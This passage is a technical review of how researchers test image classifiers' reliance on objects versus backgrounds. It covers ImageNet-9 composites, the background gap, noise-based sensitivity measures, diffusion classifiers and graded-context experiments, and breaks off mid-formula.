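# Testing Image Classifiers by Editing Objects, Backgrounds and Context

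## Objects, context and the scale of an edit

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "volcano". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled photographs. Each label names what is in the picture but does not mark where it is. A network can therefore learn to classify a photograph as "cow" because of the animal, the grass it usually stands on, or both. To find out which, researchers edit the animal or the grass, keep the other fixed, and record how the network's output changes.

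### What accuracy leaves open

For each image, the classifier computes a score for every category, called a logit, and the category with the highest logit is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which that answer matches the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) defines top-5 accuracy as the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring categories.

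Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known part of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and photographs from Flickr and search engines, with one label per photograph. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, papers on visual recognition still report top-1 accuracy on this set more often than any other figure. In their comparison, a network called EVA-02 scores highest, at 91.3%.

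Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the photographs show objects from several categories. Some of the errors counted in any ImageNet test are therefore errors in the labels. This is one reason to compare the same photographs before and after an edit, since a wrong label usually counts against the classifier on both versions.

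Even with perfect labels, a classifier's accuracy may not show which features it relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the same regularities as the training set can't distinguish these rules. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but may not do so in use. Grass in the background may be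 a similar shortcut for classifying cows.

In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge added a task in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance "rather than its image context". A correct box doesn't prove that it had, because a network might locate the cow but still identify it from the grass. Cropping out the surroundings tests their influence more directly. When Volkov and colleagues cut each photograph down to its largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. But a crop also enlarges the object and removes the framing used throughout training, so the missing surroundings may not explain the whole drop.

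### Object, context, background and mask

The object, or foreground, is the labelled thing, defined by the pixels it occupies. A mask marks those pixels in the image. Everything outside the mask is context, including other things as well as scenery. For example, one ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, which are all context for the mouse. If the label were "desk", the mouse would be part of the context. Background means the whole context treated as one unit, which a researcher removes or replaces all at once.

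*ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for programs that locate and name objects, represents an image as a pair (O, c), where O is the objects and c is the context. A background edit changes this pair to (O, c′). In *ContextShift*, O covers every annotated object, but for a classifier with one label per picture, it is the labelled object alone. The new context c′ may be a flat colour, a noise pattern or a different scene, and none of these is neutral. For example, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) points out that a plain green fill can suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass.

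All the edits considered here are semantic edits, changes that a person would describe in words, such as another scene, a missing wheel or a different colour. This excludes pixel noise, which consists of many small changes in brightness that nobody would describe that way.

The simplest method is to make a composite by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it onto the background of another. Inpainting instead fills a masked region of a picture with new content that fits the rest. It can remove an object by masking it, or give the object a new background by masking everything else.

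The new content often comes from a generative model. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the other network learns to tell those images from real photographs, and the generator improves until the two are hard to tell apart. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy photographs a little at a time, and can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. A written description can steer the result, which makes diffusion models convenient for inpainting.

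### Measuring reliance

Any of these methods can disturb a classifier for reasons unrelated to the feature under test. A pasted cow may have a ragged outline or light from the wrong side. Researchers therefore add a control edit, which uses the same procedure but leaves the feature under test unchanged, and subtract its effect:

reliance = Pr[ f(x_edit) ≠ y ] − Pr[ f(x_control) ≠ y ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, y is the correct answer, and Pr is the share of test images. Reliance is the error rate under the edit that changes the feature minus the error rate under the control edit.

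The formula follows *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026), which states it for models that answer written questions about pictures (vision-language models). One of the paper's tests erases an object, leaves the things that usually accompany it, and asks the model whether the object is there. The control uses the same edited picture but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent. The correct answer to both questions is "no", and both involve the same inpainting, so the difference in error comes from the model associating the remaining things with the erased object.

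In an invented example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A researcher then pastes each object onto a background from another photograph of the same category, the kind of control that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used in *Noise or Signal* (2020), and the classifier labels 84 correctly. With backgrounds from other categories, it labels 70 correctly. Accuracy drops by 20 points in total, but the pasting accounts for 6 of those points, and reliance on the background accounts for the other 14.

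The figure of 14 depends on the assumption that pasting does the same damage in both versions. It is also a net figure, so the swap may have made 14 correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made 20 wrong and corrected 6. If the same-category backgrounds were already slightly odd for the particular objects, the background caused part of the 6 attributed to pasting, and 14 is too low.

The correction can be large. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a control in which an image editor rebuilt a picture under an instruction to preserve its content. In one of two prompting set-ups, removing an object shifted a model's answers by an average of 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rebuilding the picture with nothing removed shifted them by 0.035, more than a third as much.

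Error rates also miss changes too small to alter the classifier's answer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure how much the logit of the original answer drops when a feature is removed. Suppose "cow" scores 9 and "horse" 4, and removing the grass lowers "cow" to 6. The grass contributed 3, but the answer is still "cow", so the error rate does not change. The logit measure detects more changes, while the error rate counts only those that a user of the classifier would notice.

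### Three meanings of granularity

Papers use "granularity", or "coarse" and "fine", for three different properties of an edit. The first is spatial extent. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms this way, so a coarse edit alters a large region and the finest edit alters a single pixel. The second is the unit that changes, which can be a scene, object, part or texture. The third is how unusual the new content is for the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) varies only this third property, by pasting objects into scenes at increasing semantic distance, from the scene of a closely related category to that of a remote one.

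A few invented edits to a photograph of a cow in a pasture show how freely the three vary:

| Edit | Area changed | Unit changed | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another pasture behind the cow | large | background | ordinary |
| A beach behind the cow | large | background | unusual |
| Zebra stripes on a cow that fills the frame | large | texture | very unusual |
| Horns removed | small | part | ordinary |

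The zebra stripes are worth remembering because coarse edits are easily mistaken for background edits. In one example from Dunn and colleagues, the large changes to a picture of a volcano include a darker sky, an eruption of lava and a new outcrop of rock in the foreground. The sky is context, but the lava arguably belongs to the volcano. If the classifier then gives a wrong answer, the size of the edit doesn't show which of the two was responsible. Finding out requires a mask and an edit confined to one side of it. A background edit can also be small, since replacing the background behind a cow that fills the frame changes only a narrow strip of pixels.

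The scale of an edit can also differ from the scale of what the classifier relies on. Replacing the garden behind a hummingbird may change the answer only because the garden contained a bird feeder. A large edit that changes the answer shows that something in the edited region matters, and smaller edits are needed to identify it. These can fail, though, if the region contains several clues and the classifier can still use the others when one is removed.

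### Sensitivity, sufficiency and fault

A classifier is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature changes the answer, and a feature is sufficient if it produces the answer alone. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, treat sensitivity and sufficiency as fundamentally different, because an image can carry the same information in more than one place. For example, a classifier might answer "hummingbird" whenever an image contains the bird, a feeder or both. Erasing the feeder from a picture of both doesn't change the answer, so the measured reliance on the feeder is zero, even though a picture of an empty feeder is enough to produce "hummingbird".

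*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) formally distinguishes sufficient from necessary sets of pixels. A sufficient set is a minimal set that gives the original answer when all other pixels are masked. A necessary set is a minimal set that changes the answer when only its pixels are masked. The paper also shows that revealing more of an image can make the answer wrong. In one photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for the answer "ladybug". Adding a handful more changed the answer to "newt", although the full picture gave "ladybug" again. Whether a set is sufficient therefore depends on what fills the rest of the image.

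Bersch and colleagues measured both properties on ImageNet photographs. To test whether the background was sufficient, they inpainted the object away. Six models still predicted the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. To test sensitivity to the background, they placed objects on plain or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, though this drop also includes any damage from cutting out the objects. The two results are close in size, but they measure different properties and need not involve the same pictures.

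Neither property settles whether the dependence is a fault. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) notes that people use context too, and calls a feature "harmful" only if it triggers a category when no object of that category is present. In its real version of the feeder example above, four ImageNet classifiers assigned the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds. This tests whether the feature alone is sufficient to trigger the label, so an experiment that only swaps backgrounds behind visible objects could miss the fault.

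Other researchers use different criteria for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found four in the literature. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. This meets all four criteria: the token is irrelevant to the disease, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could injure someone. The criteria give conflicting results when a classifier uses a field to recognise a cow. People also find a cow easier to recognise in a field, but a classifier that needs the field will fail when the cow is on a beach.

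Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* distinguishes primary, contextual and irrelevant features. A primary feature is informative about the category by itself, meaning that p(category | x) ≠ p(category) for some value x of the feature. A contextual feature is informative only in combination with other features, and an irrelevant feature is not informative even in combination. For spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant. For images, Turney's example of a contextual feature is lighting, which does not reveal what an object is but affects how to interpret its colours.

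"Contextual" in this sense differs from "context" meaning the pixels outside the mask. If most pictures of cows show grass and most other pictures do not, grass is a primary feature, like horns. A classifier that uses grass has learned a real correlation in its training photographs, but Turney's types describe a particular dataset, and a feature's type can change when the dataset does. If a camera is fixed above one pasture, every picture contains grass, with or without a cow, so grass is irrelevant. A classifier that needs only grass to report a cow will then report cows in an empty field.

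## Cutting objects out and replacing their backgrounds

In 2017 Zhu, Xie and Yuille tested AlexNet, an early image network, on ImageNet photographs in which a black rectangle hid the object. AlexNet still classified some of them correctly, so the backgrounds held usable information. But the rectangles made every picture look strange, and the result didn't show how much a background matters when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues studied that question in 2020 with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in eight versions that separately keep, hide or replace the object and the background.

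### How ImageNet-9 works

The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each merges the ImageNet categories that share an ancestor in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. "Dog" covers 116 categories and "fish" covers 16. The classes are this broad because too few ImageNet photographs have a box drawn around the object to fill the original categories. Each class has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs, so the test set has 4,050.

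Xiao and colleagues kept photographs with exactly one box and used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace the object's outline. They then went through the test set by hand, removing bad outlines and any "background" that still showed an object of the class. The eight versions are:

| Version | Object | Background | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | nothing (the baseline) |
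| Only-BG-B | black box | kept | the background, plus the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | box covered with a repeated strip of background | kept | the background, with a less obvious box |
| No-FG | black silhouette | kept | the background, plus the object's shape |
| Only-FG | kept | black | the object |
| Mixed-Same | kept | from the same class | the damage done by pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from a random class | that damage, plus the loss of a helpful background |
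| Mixed-Next | kept | from the next class on the list | that damage, plus a consistently wrong background |

An inpainting network would have filled the boxes more smoothly, but Xiao and colleagues avoided one because it might have learned that a hole in a flower usually contains an insect, and so painted the insect back in.

Mixed-Same serves as the control edit for Mixed-Rand, because its composites have the same rough edges and remnants of the old background, but the new background still suits the class. The difference in accuracy between the two is what Xiao and colleagues call the background gap:

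background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The subtraction matters a good deal for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy on a larger collection of photographs from the nine classes. It scored 96.3% on Original, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, so it lost 6.4 points to pasting and 14.3 to the change of background. A second copy, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, scored 96.2%, 82.3% and 76.3%, so it lost 13.9 points to pasting and only 6.0 to the change of background. Anyone who compared only Original with Mixed-Rand would have seen losses of 20.7 and 19.9 points and concluded that the two copies relied on backgrounds about equally.

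The same pattern held for the other networks. Those trained on the nine classes had gaps of about 13 to 22 points, and those trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes caused the difference, since training a network to distinguish 116 kinds of dog might make it rely more on the dog than the background. They trained networks on the same photographs divided into 9 to 144 classes, but the finest division narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more photographs barely changed the gap, and they left the difference unexplained.

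The gap is probably a slight underestimate, because if Mixed-Rand draws its backgrounds evenly from all nine classes, one in nine still comes from the object's own class. Mixed-Next avoids these matches but introduces a different regularity, since every dog gets a background from the same wrong class.

The background-only versions test whether a background is enough to classify a photograph. Networks trained on them, which never saw an object, classified about 40 to 50% of the test photographs correctly, against 11% for guessing. Not all of that accuracy came from scenery, because a network trained on objects against black still got about 23% on background-only pictures. It apparently used the size of the covered box as a clue to the size of the object.

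### The worst background for each object

Testing with random backgrounds measures the average case. Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case by checking, for each object, whether any available background would make the network predict the background's class. They found one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds were far more effective than others. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and about two thirds of non-insect objects were misclassified this way on at least one insect background.

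A ragged outline alone is unlikely to explain this, because an answer counts only if it matches the new background's class. But the 87.5% figure comes from many attempts per object, so it is a poor measure of how common such backgrounds are. With one random background per object, the nine-class ResNet-50 was wrong about a quarter of the time. The search also produces a different test set for each network. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) therefore uses one fixed hard background type for each type of object.

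Xiao and colleagues also report that networks "require" the background for about 35% of the photographs, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version wrongly. The background gap is the safer figure, because the 35% count has no Mixed-Same control. The count therefore includes objects that the network missed because of the pasting, and others that it might have recognised against plain grey but not against a misleading scene.

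Among the networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to recognise objects better and lose less accuracy when the background misled them. The weakest, a small MobileNet with 67.9% top-1 accuracy, had a gap of 13.6 points, while the strongest, with 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8. The decline was not steady, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap with an accuracy of 77.6%. Better networks also classified backgrounds alone more accurately, though this improved more slowly. They therefore seem to have improved by extracting more information from both object and background, rather than by ignoring the background, and they more often classified by the object when the two disagreed.

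Training can reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images, where the background is unrelated to the class, scored 17.3 points higher on the Mixed-Rand test set than one trained on Original. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the object. But it did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background usually helps identify the object.

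### ImageNet-9 in 2026

*DECAF* (You, 2026) ran 72 classifiers on these pictures and compared the two composites of each object individually. This avoids relying on the difference between two accuracies, in which gains on some objects cancel losses on others. A pair counted as showing background reliance if the classifier was right on the same-class background and the random-class background either changed its answer or lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.

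Most papers report only the accuracies, so the conclusion can depend on which two a reader subtracts. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. All three had the same architecture and learned from the same set of about 92 million captioned images. Two learned to make each image's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. One of these used the InfoNCE rule, also used in OpenAI's CLIP model, and the other used a variant called SigLIP. The third encoder, LeVLJEPA, learned to predict the caption's numbers from the image's numbers and the reverse, without using mismatched captions. The researchers then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its output for the Original photographs, and tested the classifier on the composites.

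SigLIP scored 96.44% on Original, 89.41% on same-class backgrounds and 78.35% on random-class backgrounds. Pasting therefore cost it 96.44 − 89.41 = 7.03 points, and the change of background cost 89.41 − 78.35 = 11.06. The total loss was 18.09 points, of which the background accounts for about 61%. The same arithmetic for all three encoders gives:

| Encoder | Original | Same class | Random class | Lost to pasting | Background gap | Total loss |
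|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 6.57 | 12.10 | 18.67 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 7.03 | 11.06 | 18.09 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 5.95 | 11.26 | 17.21 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because it has the smallest total loss. SigLIP, however, has the smallest background gap, 0.20 points below LeVLJEPA's. That difference is about eight pictures out of 4,050, so the two are practically tied, and InfoNCE is roughly a point behind. LeVLJEPA was the most accurate on all three sets, but its total loss is smaller because pasting reduces its accuracy less. That may be a useful property, though the test was meant to measure sensitivity to backgrounds.

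SigLIP's results are also surprisingly close to those of the nine-class ResNet-50 from 2020, which scored 96.3, 89.9 and 75.6. The gap is about three points smaller after six years and with a far larger training set. The comparison is loose because all of the ResNet-50 was trained on the nine classes, but only the final layer was for SigLIP. Still, that layer was trained on ordinary photographs, in which the background helps identify the object, and this may be enough to bring back the reliance on backgrounds.

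### Noise on the object or on the background

A composite removes one background and adds another, so the classifier may fail because the old one is gone or because the new one misleads it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) avoided pasting by degrading one region at a time with random pixel noise. Noise is not a semantic edit, but a mask confines it to the object or the background, so the experiment, like a composite, tests how much the classifier relies on each.

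Their dataset, RIVAL10, has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Paid workers drew a mask for each object and for features such as wings, wheels and horns. For a photograph x with object mask m (1 on the object, 0 elsewhere) and noise n, the two test images are:

noisy object = x + n·m

noisy background = x + n·(1 − m)

with any out-of-range pixel set back to the nearest allowed value. The test used seven strengths of noise and ten random draws of each, about 350,000 trials per network and region. Every network classified more than 90% of the clean test photographs correctly.

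Networks differ in how well they withstand noise of any kind, so a raw difference between the two accuracies would be hard to compare. If a network averages 85% over the two conditions, it can score at most 100% in one and 70% in the other, and the difference can't exceed 30 points. At an average of 50% it could reach 100 points. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible and call the result relative foreground sensitivity:

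RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the average of the two. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network with 95% accuracy under background noise and 75% under object noise has an RFS of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. A network with 60% and 40% has the same 20-point difference but an RFS of only 0.20. Because of this correction, a small number of pictures can change the score a lot when both accuracies are near 100%. For example, accuracies of 99% and 97% give an RFS of 0.5.

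On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. ResNets that had undergone adversarial training had the lowest RFS. Adversarial training means training on images with small worst-case pixel changes until such changes no longer alter the answer. Moayeri and colleagues found the result surprising, because earlier work had linked vulnerability to such changes with reliance on backgrounds. But it fits Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding, from tests on composites, that adversarial training did not help close the background gap.

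Networks trained to match images with captions, or with altered copies of the same images, also had a lower RFS than those trained on labels. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them, became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while the relative sensitivity of ResNets stayed about the same.

The results also varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, background noise often did more harm than object noise. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence an answer, highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. But the maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for networks whose RFS differed widely, so they would not have revealed most of the differences between networks.

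The background often covers more pixels than the object and so receives more noise in total, but Moayeri and colleagues found nearly the same trends when they held the total equal. A harder problem is that background noise can disrupt how a network processes the object even if the network never used the background. The experiment has no counterpart to Mixed-Same to measure this disruption, so a low RFS may reflect it as well as reliance on the background.

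### Classifiers made from diffusion models

The networks so far were trained to classify or to match images with text. A diffusion model can also classify. The program adds known noise to a photograph and has the model predict that noise, once with the description "a cow", once with "a horse", and so on. The right description should help the model predict the noise, so the answer is the description with the smallest error:

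answer = the y that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise added, ε̂ is the model's prediction of it, z_t is the noisy image (in the model's compressed form) and t is the noise level.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, built such a classifier from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and compared it with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. Their pictures came from ImageNet-B, whose makers rewrote the backgrounds instead of pasting new ones, and the test covered 20 categories. Top-1 accuracy was:

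| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Rewritten from the object's class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Rewritten from a caption of the photograph | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The diffusion classifier lost about 15 points of accuracy with the conflicting colours and 19 with the conflicting textures. Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's loss at about 2 points, but the accuracies they report give losses of 5.5 and 7.4 points respectively. The diffusion classifier therefore lost a little over two and a half times as much, which is still clearly more. The contrast disappears if the comparison uses error rates, because OpenCLIP's rose to three or four times its original level and the diffusion classifier's to about three times, from a much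 higher start. The pictures without a background are better evidence of a difference, since removing the background barely affected OpenCLIP but lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points. Rewriting the background seems to do little harm in itself, since both classifiers did better with backgrounds written from class names than on the originals.

Fathi and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the score adds up errors. Every pixel counts equally, so a large background contributes more than a small object, regardless of the description. In ordinary pictures, the error on the object was about 0.4 to 0.5 times the error on the background. With conflicting colours or textures, this ratio fell to 0.25 to 0.35.

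These ratios are not conclusive, because the classifier picks the description with the smallest total error. The background therefore affects the answer only where its error differs between descriptions, such as "cow" and "horse". A separate test gives more direct evidence that area matters. In scenes with several objects, the diffusion classifier had to choose between a correct description and one with a single wrong object. It was right 95% of the time when the wrong word concerned the largest object, but only 59% when it concerned a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from nearly 100% to 77%. The descriptions also differed in word order, but a further analysis suggested that size was the main cause.

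Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed the same weakness. Its accuracy fell from 42% on the original backgrounds to 27% with conflicting textures. Because it classifies poorly even on the original backgrounds, this result adds only modest support.

### Swapping backgrounds in pairs

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tracks the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, to capture effects too small to change the classifier's answer. A large margin means that the answer scored well above the runner-up.

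They worked with Waterbirds, a test set of birds pasted onto land or water, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The classifiers were two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, all frozen, which compare each picture with written descriptions. Sahoo and colleagues made four composites of each of 5,794 birds, 23,176 in all, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. Some changes replaced land with water or water with land. Others, the control, replaced one land scene with another or one water scene with another. The result is a ratio:

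ratio = average |change in margin| when the type changes / average |change in margin| when it stays the same

With descriptions that named bird species, the ratio was 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for a CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and 1.39 for SigLIP. A ratio of 1.67 means that if replacing one lake with another changes the margin by 1 unit on average, replacing the lake with a forest changes it by 1.67. Sahoo and colleagues wanted the whole confidence interval to lie above 1.5, and SigLIP did not meet this criterion. With the plainer descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird", all three encoders met it, and the highest ratio was 1.93.

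A classifier can depend on the background and still have a ratio of 1. Two lakes differ in colour, light and clutter, and if the classifier responds to those differences, they raise both averages and pull the ratio towards 1. The ratio measures only the effect of land versus water.

The measure also uses absolute changes, so it doesn't show direction, but the accuracies do. Moving birds from the unusual background to the usual one raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and the opposite move lowered it in all 12. The average of the two logits hardly depended on the type of background, with ratios between 1.04 and 1.09. This means that water favours "waterbird" over "landbird" rather than making a picture fit both descriptions better.

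A program that skips pictures when its confidence is low will therefore tend to skip birds on the unusual background if it measures confidence by the margin. With a threshold meant to let the classifier answer about 80% of the pictures, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the highest logit instead cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points, though the error rate on answered pictures rose by about 2 points. The change is not a general remedy, because on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by context, it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points.

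### Limits of pasting

A pasted object keeps the light, focus and viewpoint of its original photograph, and its size may be wrong. Li, for example, centres every object at one fixed size, so a cat fills as much of the picture as a train. The seam alone can also affect the results. In Li's test on new photographs, six of the 20 classifiers failed a check that pasted each object back into its own surroundings.

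Pasting probably does not damage both composites equally. A fish cut from one reef and pasted onto another has roughly the right colour of light and edges that blend in, whereas on a lawn it has a blue edge against green grass. Some of the background gap may therefore come from the more visible seam. Remnants of the old background reduce the gap, because a fish with a little reef still attached is easier to recognise on the lawn. Sahoo and colleagues cite pasting artifacts as one reason for caution about their own causal interpretation.

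The new backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are themselves edited. They come from the Only-BG-T pictures, in which a repeated strip of scenery covers the original object. Part of this pattern remains visible unless the pasted object covers it completely.

Pasting also replaces the whole background at once, so, as with the hummingbird's garden, a changed answer doesn't show which part of the scene the classifier had used. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the background, either. If the only part of the background it needed was the branch under a bird's feet, its answer would stay the same on a new background with a similar branch.

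## Varying the amount and the likelihood of context by degrees

Some experiments change the context in steps and measure a classifier's accuracy at each step, varying either how much context surrounds the object or how likely that context is for the object. The resulting curve shows how the loss of accuracy builds up. Swapping backgrounds shows only the size of the loss, because it compares just a few kinds of picture.

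### How much context people and networks use

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) tested people and a neural network. They used 2,259 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and chose one object in each as the target. The targets covered 55 categories. In each of ten experiments, 80 online participants saw a box marking the target's position, then saw the picture, usually for a fifth of a second, and typed one word for the target. An answer counted as correct if it matched any word that other people had given after seeing the full picture with no time limit.

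The targets came in four sizes, from 16–32 pixels across to 224–288, in pictures of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels. The amount of context was a ratio:

context-to-object ratio = area shown around the object / area of the object

The area of context was 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 128 times the area of the object. Large objects could not reach 128, because a square object 256 pixels wide leaves room for only about 19 times its own area in context.

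More context improved people's accuracy, much more for small objects than for large ones. With only a tight box around the target, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the full picture multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. That works out to about 66% and 74%, or gains of roughly 52 and 7 percentage points.

The network, CATNet, processes an enlarged crop of the object and the whole picture separately, then combines the two over several steps. Zhang and colleagues trained it only on full pictures and did not retrain it for the tests. The full picture multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest. People did better than CATNet on small objects and worse on the largest, but their accuracies are hard to compare directly because CATNet chose from 55 categories and people could type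 any word. Both gained most from context when the object was small.

Further experiments changed what the context contained. Blurring the surroundings affected people only when the blur was strong, and only the strongest blur removed the benefit of context entirely. Shuffling the picture in four pieces, with the target's piece left in place, did no harm, but using 16 or 64 pieces did. When a texture with similar low-level statistics replaced the surroundings, people did slightly worse than with almost no context. The benefit therefore seems to come from recognisable things in roughly the right places, and fine detail matters little.

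Zhang and colleagues also pasted targets into other photographs. A new context from the same category helped with small objects, though less than the original context had. A context from a different category made both people and CATNet less accurate than they were with almost no context.

### When relying on context is a fault

Elementary probability explains why small objects gain most. Suppose that, for a given category, the appearance of the object and the appearance of its surroundings vary independently. If "cow" and "horse" are equally common, then:

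odds of cow against horse = (odds from the object) × (odds from the context)

In an invented example, a field favours "cow" over "horse" by 5 to 1. A distant animal covers so few pixels that its appearance favours "cow" by only 1.2 to 1, so the combined odds of 6 to 1 come mostly from the field. The appearance of a horse close to the camera might favour "horse" by 1,000 to 1, and the same field would only reduce this to 200 to 1. An ideal classifier would use the field in both pictures, but the field would hardly ever change its answer about the nearby horse.

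Using context is therefore sensible when the object is unclear. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of research on programs that locate objects, notes that people can infer a partly hidden object from the things around it. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against the common practice of treating every link between object and background as spurious. They show that context can be critical, as in identifying a particular dog from its owners, but can also mislead, as with a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, which could be mistaken for a snow leopard. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

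A classifier can give context too much weight, for example by labelling a clearly visible horse a cow because it stands in a field. It can also rely on a shortcut, such as linking fields with cows, that fails on farms that keep horses in the fields and cows indoors. Removing the context doesn't distinguish these faults from sensible use of context, since even an ideal classifier loses some accuracy without it. A better test puts a clearly visible object on an unlikely background and compares the result with the same object on a blank one. If the classifier recognises the object only on the blank background, the object's pixels were enough to identify it and the unlikely background caused the error.

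Janouskova and colleagues try to use context without being misled by it. Their method classifies both the full picture and a crop of the object, weights each answer's confidence by a score from an object detector, and keeps the answer with the higher result. In one picture, CLIP labelled the crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the full picture "car" with 80%, and the method correctly chose "car". In another, it labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the full picture "tennis ball" with 89%, and the method correctly chose "apple". The second example also shows a weakness of the method. A misleading background can produce high confidence, so the method might have chosen "tennis ball" if the apple had been slightly less clear.

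### Backgrounds at increasing distance

ImageNet-OOC1k, a test set that Bersch and colleagues released in 2026, varies how well the background suits the object. They took ImageNet photographs with object masks and removed the objects by inpainting. A person supervised each removal and rejected backgrounds that looked wrong. This left 1,137 backgrounds, made up of 558 natural scenes, 533 scenes with people or human-made surroundings, and 46 others. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 categories.

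They then needed a distance between each object and each background. A classifier's last layer holds one row of weights per category. It computes a category's logit by multiplying that row with the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for the image. If two categories have similar rows, similar images raise the scores of both. For classifier m, the distance between categories i and j is:

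D_m(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

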